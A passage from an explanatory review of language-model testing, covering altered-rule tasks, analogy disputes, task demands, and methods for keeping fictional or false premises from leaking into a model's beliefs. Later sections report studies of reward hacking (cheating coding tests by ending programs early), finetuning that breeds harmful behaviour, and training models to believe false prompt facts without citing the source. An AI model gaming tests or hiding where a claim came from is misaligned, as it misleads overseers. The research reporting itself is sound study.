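Machines can face limits that people don't. One image-recognition program had to choose from a fixed list of labels, which makes it less absurd that it labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle". Firestone and a colleague found that people given labels from the same list agreed with such programs more often than chance would predict.

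### Excuses and undeserved credit

If a tester can always blame the conditions for a failure, no result can show an inability. Firestone describes one failure that he thinks nobody should excuse this way. Image-recognition networks of the time could not reliably tell whether two simple shapes were the same or different. Neither limited visual acuity nor a restricted choice of labels explained the failure. On one version of the task, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million.

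A correct answer also doesn't prove that a model has the ability being tested. The imaginary program described earlier, which repeats the last country named, gets the Eiffel Tower question right but cannot reason from a premise.

Critics also tend to compare machines with an idealised person, which Buckner calls "anthropofabulation" in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*. The remedy is to test people on the same questions. In the dispute over analogies below, people often did badly.

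### Addition in base 9

The best-documented dispute about competence in language models concerns familiar tasks with altered rules. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, altered 11 tasks, including chess, programming and guitar chords. In arithmetic, they asked for sums in other bases. Base 9 has no digit 9, so the number after 8 is written 10. To add 45 and 36 in base 9:

1. 5 + 6 is eleven, which is one nine and two left over. Write 2 and carry 1.
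2. 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 82.

In ordinary arithmetic the answer is 81. A model that gives 81 has applied the familiar rule instead of the stated one, which is a form of override. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on two-digit sums.

| Base | No request for reasoning | Asked to think step by step | Step by step, after 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
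| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% |

GPT-4 named the next number in base 9 in 90% of cases, so it had mostly understood the rule. The arithmetic was not much harder than in more familiar bases. Addition takes the same steps in base 8 as in base 9, yet GPT-4 did far better in base 8. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, so it had probably seen many more examples of them. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had some general ability but also relied on procedures that worked only for the familiar version of a task.

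This is harder to call an inability given the last column, where GPT-4 did most base-9 sums correctly with 16 examples in its prompt and no further training. So it could carry out the method once shown how, but it often failed to work the method out from a description of the rule. Those are different abilities, and a tester should say which one a score measures.

The test closest to the Paris example used logic problems. When Wu and colleagues rewrote the premises to contradict common sense, GPT-4's accuracy with step-by-step reasoning fell from 98.8% to 82.7%.

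### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

The argument over analogies began with *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022), which reported that GPT-3 matched or surpassed people on most of the paper's tests. Some of these were letter puzzles. If "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", what does "i j k l" become? Most people answer "i j k m".

Hodel and West objected in *Response* (2023) that such puzzles might resemble GPT-3's training data. When they rearranged the alphabet and used larger steps between letters, GPT-3 did much worse than people on nearly every type of puzzle.

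Lewis and Mitchell (2024) tested this more systematically in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Each prompt printed the alphabet to use, in which some letters had changed places or symbols had replaced the letters. On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75.4% across all the alphabets, and GPT-4 averaged 45.2%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while GPT-4 got worse as the alphabet became stranger. Yet GPT-4 was right at least 97% of the time when asked which letter came before or after another in an altered alphabet.

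Another test used grids of numbers with one number missing. When the gap was in the bottom right corner, GPT-4 scored 81% and people scored 72%. When it could be anywhere, GPT-4's score fell to 48%, while people scored 77%.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) argued in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the letter results were due to language models' poor counting, because solving a puzzle in a scrambled alphabet requires working out each letter's position. They therefore tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It did about as well as people (P = 0.496 for the difference), while GPT-4 without code did much worse.

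With code, GPT-4 still failed many of the puzzles. The published error counts imply that it solved 40 of the 60 that used neighbouring letters and 30 of the 60 that used letters two places apart. People scored 51.5% on the second kind, close to GPT-4's 50%. This is only rough evidence that the two were equal, because a score of 50% on 60 puzzles has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. GPT-4 also failed all 20 puzzles in which it had to repair a sequence, although 16 of its answers followed a different rule that fitted the example.

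The comparison also changed two things at once. The version with code could reason at length before answering, whereas the prompt for the version without code asked only for the answer. Testing a version that could reason but not run code would have shown which change helped. Some evidence suggests that code mattered. On one type of puzzle, GPT-4 failed nine times when it didn't use code to measure the step between letters, and succeeded the one time it did.

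Lewis and Mitchell reply that nobody needs to know that b is the sixth letter of an alphabet to say what follows it. This is a good objection, since GPT-4 had passed a check of whether it could say what follows a letter. Trouble counting letters also can't explain the results on the number grids, but the position of the gap might. When the gap comes last, the missing number is the next piece of text, which is what a language model learns to predict. Moving the gap removes that advantage.

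### Where the dispute stands now

In November, Long, Xu and Parhi (*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, 2026) gave five newer models the scrambled-alphabet puzzles from the counting study.

| Model | Neighbouring letters | Letters two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
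| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

Language models can solve these puzzles, and the best do far better than the people in the earlier study. The failures that Lewis and Mitchell found were therefore limited to particular models. But GPT-5.4 and GPT-4 are different models, so GPT-5.4's success doesn't show that GPT-4 had the ability but failed to use it. We also can't tell whether counting was the obstacle, because Long and colleagues don't report whether the models could run code.

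The amount of reasoning made some difference. At low effort, GPT-5.4 scored 89.3% on neighbouring letters. The weaker models' results are also harder to interpret, because the scoring accepted only one answer per puzzle. GLM-5.3 repaired 7% of the sequences with letters two places apart, but some of its wrong answers may have followed another valid rule, as GPT-4's did.

### Difficulties that come from the test

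Psychologists use the term "task demands" for difficulties in a test that are separate from the ability it is meant to measure. When a child is tested on arithmetic, putting a sum into a story adds a task demand because the child must also understand the story. Using larger numbers does not, because it makes the arithmetic itself harder.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion weights. For number-grid analogies and trick questions, they compared writing an answer with choosing between given answers. For grammar and predicting words, they compared asking the model a question with reading off the probabilities it gave to the text. They measured the difference in accuracy on three of the four tasks as

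demand gap = log odds of success on the easier format − log odds of success on the harder one

where the log odds of a success rate p are log(p / (1 − p)). A model that scores 80% and 50% has a gap of log 4 − log 1 ≈ 1.4. One that scores 95% and 90% has a gap of log 19 − log 9 ≈ 0.7.

Smaller models tended to have larger gaps, and the relationship was statistically significant for every task except the trick questions. One model also showed its ability earlier in training when the format was easier. A small model's failure is therefore weaker evidence of inability than the same failure in a large one.

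Guessing may account for part of this. A model with no ability at all will guess the right one of two answers half the time but will hardly ever write it unaided, so it will show a large gap even though it has no unused ability. The grammar result avoids this problem, because guessing gives 50% in both formats, but it was only just significant (p = .046).

### Recognising an invention and answering anyway

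A model may also have relevant information and not use it. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had 13 models invent concepts in subjects such as physics and law and write multiple-choice questions about them. Each question had four options, and the model that wrote it marked one as correct. Other models then had to answer without having seen anything else about the concept.

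When the models answered, they chose the marked answer 54% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. This rose to 86% when the author had first written a paragraph about the concept, even though the answering model never saw it. Three researchers who tried 340 of the questions did much worse. The models probably did well because models with similar training invent similar things, so one can often guess what another would have made up.

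To see whether the models realised that the concepts were invented, Zhou and colleagues added a fifth option saying that the concept did not exist. They also showed models the paragraphs and asked whether each described a real concept. On average, models recognised the paragraphs as fiction much more often than they chose the fifth option. So a model's answer to "Is this real?" predicts poorly whether it will treat the concept as real when answering another question.

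The original prompt asked only for a letter, which could explain why a model played along. The fifth option largely rules out that explanation. However, the two tests used different texts. A paragraph contains more clues than a question, so a model might have detected the invention in the paragraph but missed it in the question. A stricter test would use the same question both times, first asking whether the concept exists and then asking for an answer, and would include real concepts as a control.

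### A diagnostic procedure

When a model fails a test, the tester can make five changes, one at a time, and compare each result with the original.

| Change | Good results suggest | Poor results suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Simplify the format, for example by offering a choice of countries | The original format hid some ability | The format was not the main obstacle |
| State the frame explicitly: "Answer as if Paris were in Italy" | The model had misread what the user wanted | It can't or won't follow the premise even when the request is clear |
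| Allow more reasoning | It can reach the answer but needs more steps | More steps don't help, or they lead back to the familiar answer |
| Test the parts separately | It has the facts and accepts the premise, so the trouble is in combining them | It lacks a fact or never adopted the premise |
| Give people the same items | The items are fair | The items or the answer key may be at fault |

It is best to make the last change first, because people's answers may show that there is no failure to explain. If people also say that excessive rain is bad for cacti, the model's answer shouldn't count as an error.

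Testing each part separately lets us estimate how well the model should do on the full question. Suppose it gives the tower's location correctly in 98% of wordings and follows the premise in 95%. If the errors are independent, it should get both right in 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 93% of cases. A score of 60% on the full question would then suggest that the model has difficulty combining the two parts.

Each change can also make a model look better than it is. With a choice of k countries, a simple correction for guessing is

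corrected score = (score − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

so 60% with two choices becomes 20%. An explicit instruction may encourage the model to copy the premise, which a tester can detect by also asking where the Brandenburg Gate is. Worked examples may teach a method that the model didn't have. More reasoning can even hurt, as it did for GPT-4 in base 8.

If none of the changes helps and people find the items easy, the tester has good evidence that this model lacks the ability. One success with helpful wording is much weaker evidence that the model has the ability, and several varied successes are better evidence. A developer can't defend a claim that a model is free of leakage by showing that it does well under better conditions, because users may still get wrong answers to ordinary questions.

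### Four failures with different explanations

Applied to the failures in earlier sections, the procedure gives different answers.

**Override** has at least two explanations. Many silent corrections in summaries probably came from misjudging what the user wanted, since a clearer instruction removed about half of them. The models that let known outcomes affect their forecasts already had an explicit instruction, so that explanation doesn't fit them. They may be unable to keep a known outcome from affecting their probability estimates, but a tester should give the same task to people who know the outcomes before concluding that.

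Models that resist moral dilemmas are often able to answer them. GPT-4o, for example, answered the lever question almost every time after a change of wording. When a model silently changes the case, the failure needs a separate diagnosis, because the model may have missed an altered condition or noticed it and still given the famous answer. Asking the model about that condition would help to tell which happened.

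If the tester has already checked that the model knows a fact, leakage can't come from ignorance of it. In Shnaidman's experiment, replacing the conversation with a neutral summary usually restored the original answers, so the models still had the facts. They either lacked a way to discount a statement that was still in the prompt or failed to use one. The models were all fairly small, so Hu and Frank's results are a reason to repeat the test in an easier format before calling this an inability. Readers also pick up errors from stories they know are fiction, so the comparison with people matters here too.

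**Label loss in training** looks most like inability, as with the English speaker who doesn't know Mandarin. Penman's model could use a fiction label that appeared in its prompt, with some help from the instructions, but not one that appeared in its finetuning documents. In Slocum and colleagues' related experiments, warnings and extra reasoning made little difference. The model may not have learned to connect the claim with the label, in which case rewording the question can't help.

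A tester could check this with an easier, multiple-choice question about where the model has come across Ed Sheeran's Olympic victory, with news reports, fictional articles and neither as the choices. If models finetuned on labelled articles chose "fictional articles" more often than models finetuned on unlabelled ones, they would have stored something about the label without using it in their ordinary answers. If both groups chose it equally often, that would be further evidence that finetuning had taught the claim but not the label.

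## Making the separation hold

A developer who finds override or leakage can change the prompt, the training data or the training process. Changing the prompt is easiest, but it does little about a claim the model has already learned through finetuning.

### Prompts and fresh conversations

One option is to tell the model that some of what it has read may apply only to a story, a test or an earlier task. *MemTrapBench* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest measurement. It contains 1,050 conversations that establish a habit or premise, each followed by a question to which it doesn't apply. In 200 of them the premise is plainly false. One redefines "teratogenic effects" (harm to an unborn child) as beneficial, and the model must later say whether a drug with such effects is reassuring. On these 200 items, Gemini 3 Flash scored 95.9 out of 100 without the earlier conversation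 and 81.9 with it. Qwen3 30B fell from 91.2 to 65.8.

The researchers then added a system prompt telling the model to check whether a memory applies before using it. On a sample of 200 items of all kinds, this raised scores by 2.5 to 14.9 points, depending on the model and memory system. When Gemini had the full conversation, its score rose by 11.8 points, roughly half of what it had lost from having the conversation. Scores on a standard memory test did not fall. The effect on leakage is unknown, because there are no separate figures for the false premises and the score also counts format and concision.

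*MemTrapBench* omits exit signals by design. In Shnaidman's experiment with an insistent user, asking the model to ignore the false claims rarely restored its original answers. Shnaidman also deleted the user's claims one message at a time, in five combinations of model and question set where a large residue remained. The residue was 46 points with the full history, 41 without the most insistent message, and 28 without the two most insistent. It disappeared only after he had deleted every message containing the claims. Trimming a conversation therefore helps only partly unless it removes every statement of the premise.

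Adding the truth worked much better than asking the model to forget the falsehood. When Shnaidman kept the whole history but added trusted evidence about the question, accuracy rose from 37% to 93%, and the share of answers that followed the user's false claim fell from 41% to 4%. These results are a best case because the evidence came from the test's answer key. A product would have to find the evidence itself, perhaps with a web search. A user can similarly write "The story is over, and Paris is in France", but has to know which premise might affect later factual answers.

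A fresh conversation removes the premise along with everything else, including the plot that a novelist may want to return to. Resetting the context can still improve a model's performance on some tasks. In *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026), it raised accuracy on 100 coding tasks from 83% to 92%, though none involved a false premise. If the user needs to continue, a neutral summary is a reasonable compromise, since it usually restored the original answers in Shnaidman's experiment.

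Override needs a different prompt, such as the instruction to use only the given text, which reduces silent corrections but also discourages open ones.

### Training on examples

Finetuning on counterfactual questions can reduce override, but in Yamin and colleagues' experiments it also made small models worse at questions that needed only stored facts. Park and colleagues trained models to handle a withdrawn premise and got large gains on whichever task they trained. But on one set of logic problems, training on the candidate puzzle reduced accuracy in cases where the answer should change, by 3.6 points on average and by 12.4 points for Gemma 3 4B. Some of the models may have learned to keep their first answer more often rather than to reconsider the evidence.

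### Inoculation

Inoculation prompting is meant to stop a behaviour from spreading beyond the training examples that contain it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions answered in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used both in unrelated conversations. In another run, they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and left it out at test time. This model answered in English, though still often in capitals.

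The method also reduced more serious side effects. Finetuning a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers on other subjects. Putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples almost completely prevented this for insecure code and two other datasets, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour each dataset taught.

Tan and colleagues think the prompt works by making the behaviour less surprising. If a model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.01, its loss on that word is −log 0.01 ≈ 4.6. If the prompt raises the probability to 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, so training should change the weights less. A prompt that resembled an effective one but didn't mention the behaviour did not work, which supports this explanation.

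This explanation may be incomplete, though. A fiction label should also make a strange claim less surprising, but Slocum and colleagues' longer disclaimers gave little protection against plausible false claims, even though they named those claims. It may matter that an inoculation prompt tells the model how to behave, while a label only describes a text. Slocum and colleagues also found that an instruction to pretend worked better than a disclaimer.

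Inoculation has side effects too. GPT-4.1 was worse at learning to write in capitals when the prompt mentioned Spanish. The suppressed behaviour can also return. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write insecure code" could still bring out harmful answers on other subjects. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) tested two sizes of Qwen2.5 and found that a prompt brings the behaviour back more strongly when it puts the model in an internal state like the one it was in during training. Similarity in wording predicted the effect less well. Testers should therefore try a range of prompts related to the training frame, as well as neutral ones.

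An inoculation prompt has to be present during the training it protects against. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to supply the framing beforehand by finetuning Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents. These described reward hacking, which means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in a test instead of doing the task, as an acceptable way to help developers find such flaws. The researchers then rewarded the model for passing coding tests that it could cheat, for example by ending the program before the tests ran.

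The documents led the model to describe reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. But after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its scores, averaged over ten measures of harmful or deceptive behaviour, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. Models given an inoculation prompt during the reward training scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

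Jose and Stastny suggest that synthetic documents can create a new association but don't easily override an existing one, such as the association between cheating and bad character. In a second experiment, their documents described reward hackers as judging actions by their consequences, an association the original model didn't have. After the same reward training, the model gave more reasons based on consequences when answering ethical questions.

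This is a good explanation, but the experiments cover only one model and one set of coding problems. Timing may also matter, because the model saw the inoculation prompt, but not the documents, while it practised cheating. Mixing the documents into the reward training would test that. In any case, a model can answer direct questions about a frame correctly without the frame controlling what it learns next.

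### In-context distillation

Labels on documents do little in ordinary finetuning, but the same model can use a label in its prompt. In-context distillation takes advantage of this by using two copies of the model. The teacher reads a prompt saying that the material is fictional and answers questions about it. The student trains on the unlabelled documents and also learns to match the teacher's answers without seeing that prompt:

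total loss = loss on the documents + β × mismatch with the teacher

β sets the teacher's weight. Penman got similar results with values of 0.5, 1 and 2. In the main comparison, the student treated the claims as false in 95% of answers about Ed Sheeran's fictional Olympic victory and 100% of answers about the invented dentist. Its scores on two general tests, TruthfulQA and GPQA, were close to the original model's.

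The drawback is that every new subject needs its own questions and teacher answers. Penman didn't try the method on the 74 other invented subjects because that would have taken about 1,000 new questions. A developer with a large collection of novels would have to know which claims each one contains before training on it.

### Editing what the model learns from a document

Penman's own method, Goggles, trains a set of small networks once and then uses them on documents they weren't trained on. These networks, which Penman calls editors, change the gradient, the set of numbers used in training to adjust each weight to reduce the loss.

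The method leaves the model's original weights W alone and trains a small adapter beside them, made of two matrices A and B. For an input x,

output = Wx + BAx

Each adapter has its own editor. When the model trains on a document, the following happens:

1. The model reads the document, which has no fiction label, and the training process calculates the loss and gradient as usual.
2. For each token, the editor reads the activity entering the adapter, the gradient at the adapter's output, and the adapter's current output. These show what the text is, what training is about to teach, and what the adapter has already learned.
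3. The editor calculates a correction for each token and averages the corrections over the document.
4. The training process adds the average to the gradient and updates A and B.

After training, the developer removes the editors. What remains is an ordinary finetuned model.

Training the editors requires a loop around this process. Penman finetuned a new adapter on some documents through the editors, then asked the resulting model questions about their subject. As in distillation, the target answers came from a teacher, a copy of the original Qwen3 8B whose prompt called the material fictional. Penman also asked unrelated questions, on which the model was supposed to answer as it had before. The editors then changed to reduce the sum of the two mismatches. For each word, the mismatch is

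mismatch = Σ p(student) × log[p(student) / p(teacher)]

where the sum runs over the possible next words. Suppose the teacher gives "fictional" a probability of 0.9 and "real" 0.1, and the student does the reverse. The mismatch is 0.1 × log(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 1.76. If they agree, it is zero.

The training material included about 40,000 documents on 4,000 invented subjects, plus four of Mayne and colleagues' six document sets. The finetuning runs started at 20 steps and gradually lengthened to as many as 300. Editors trained only on the shortest runs badly damaged the model in a longer run, and its TruthfulQA score fell to 12%. Training one set of editors took 12 hours on 16 H100 chips.

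Penman trained a second set of editors to teach a different frame, in which the documents were test material planted by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The table shows how often each model treated the claims as false.

| Method | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning, labelled documents | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| In-context distillation | 95% | 100% | Not tested | Not tested |
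| Goggles, fiction frame | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |
| Goggles, Redwood frame | 99% | 90% | 93% | 98% |

The fiction frame averages 88%. Penman's headline figure of about 91% seems to be an average over both frames. An appendix gives 90% instead of 94% for the fiction frame on Sheeran, and 90% instead of 95% for distillation. These differences are small compared with the gap between Goggles and labels. The judging is a weaker point, because Qwen3 8B itself judged the answers about the novelists and mixed subjects, while GPT-5.5 judged the other two sets.

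The editors seem to do little damage to other knowledge. TruthfulQA and GPQA scores stayed within the margin of error, and the fiction frame barely changed answers about real facts related to the invented subjects. The Redwood model also used its frame selectively, naming Redwood in 79% of the answers in which it rejected claims about the dentist and in none of its answers to neutral questions. This suggests it had learned something about where the claims came from, rather than only learning to deny them.

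Penman reports that the frame persists under further training that pushes the model towards believing the claim. In the Sheeran and dentist tests, the models trained for 656 steps, more than twice the longest run used to train the editors, and didn't come to believe the claims. But the editors were still acting on every document about the claims. The results don't show what would happen if a developer removed the editors and then finetuned the model on more articles about Sheeran's gold medal, which anyone relying on the method would need to test.

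All the results come from one author and one model with 8 billion weights, and from a single trained set of editors for each frame. Each new frame, base model or adapter design needs another training run. Penman warns that the model may not learn the frame if finetuning changes the weights more slowly than it did when the editors were trained, although the Sheeran and dentist runs worked at a tenth of that rate. Somebody also has to choose which documents go through the editors. A novel may contain true facts that the model doesn't know yet, and the method could teach it to call those fictional too.

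### Removing the separation on purpose

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger set out to do the opposite. They wanted one model that would believe any fact in its prompt, so that researchers wouldn't have to finetune a new model for each set of false beliefs. They finetuned Qwen3 8B on synthetic documents about many false facts, then tested it on new ones. In training, each document came after a prompt that stated its false fact in a marked section.

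An answer counted as belief only if it relied on the fact without naming the prompt as the source. On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. From 100 to 10,000 facts, each tenfold increase added about 0.1.

The original model's score is low partly because it often cites the prompt. On one set of 80 facts, 30% of its answers went along with the false fact, but only 8% did so without citing the prompt. This shows that a model can use a claim and keep track of its source while the source is in context, which is part of keeping a premise in its frame. It doesn't show that the model doubts the claim, since it could also write "according to the provided facts" about a true statement. Replacing the false facts with true ones and counting the citations would show whether the habit depends on the facts being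 false.

The habit of citing the prompt was harder to train away in a larger model. With the same kind of finetuning, Qwen3.6 27B acted on the false facts about 90% of the time, but its belief rate without citing the prompt never rose above 0.2. For the smaller model, Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded answers that acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt. This reduced citing further, but they note that it may only have taught the model not to mention its source.

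They therefore looked for signs of disbelief in the model's internal activity. Their tool, a Jacobian lens, translates the activity in a middle layer into the form used by the final layer, which determines the model's next word. They counted how many of the ten highest-ranked words meant "false", "wrong", "mistaken" or something similar, in English or Chinese. Just after a false statement in the marked part of the prompt, the original model averaged 0.534 such words, compared with 0.007 after a true one. In the trained model the difference almost vanished, with averages of 0.013 and 0.010.

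This is better evidence of lost separation than the answers are, although the model could still represent falsehood in a way that the word count doesn't detect. The training also had an unwanted effect on simple false statements that lacked the special marking. With these in the prompt, the count fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. Refitting the lens to each trained model gave similar results, so an outdated lens doesn't explain the drop.

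They also tested whether the models could still tell real things from invented ones. For example, they asked whether orrenite, an invented mineral, was real or fictional, and compared the probabilities of those two words. The table gives the average probability of "real" for each group and the reality separation defined earlier.

| Model | Real things | Invented things | Reality separation |
|---|---|---|---|
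| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Trained to believe facts in the prompt | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |
| Finetuned on documents about one false fact (average of 25 models) | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |

The models still recognised real things, but separation fell because they accepted invented ones more often, especially after ordinary document finetuning. Separation stayed at 0.925 or higher for all three models on famous fiction, such as Hogwarts, so a test that used only famous fiction would miss most of the damage. Goggles could cause the opposite error, making a model call real but obscure things fictional. A tester could check for this by asking a model trained with Goggles about little-known real novelists as well as Penman's invented ones.
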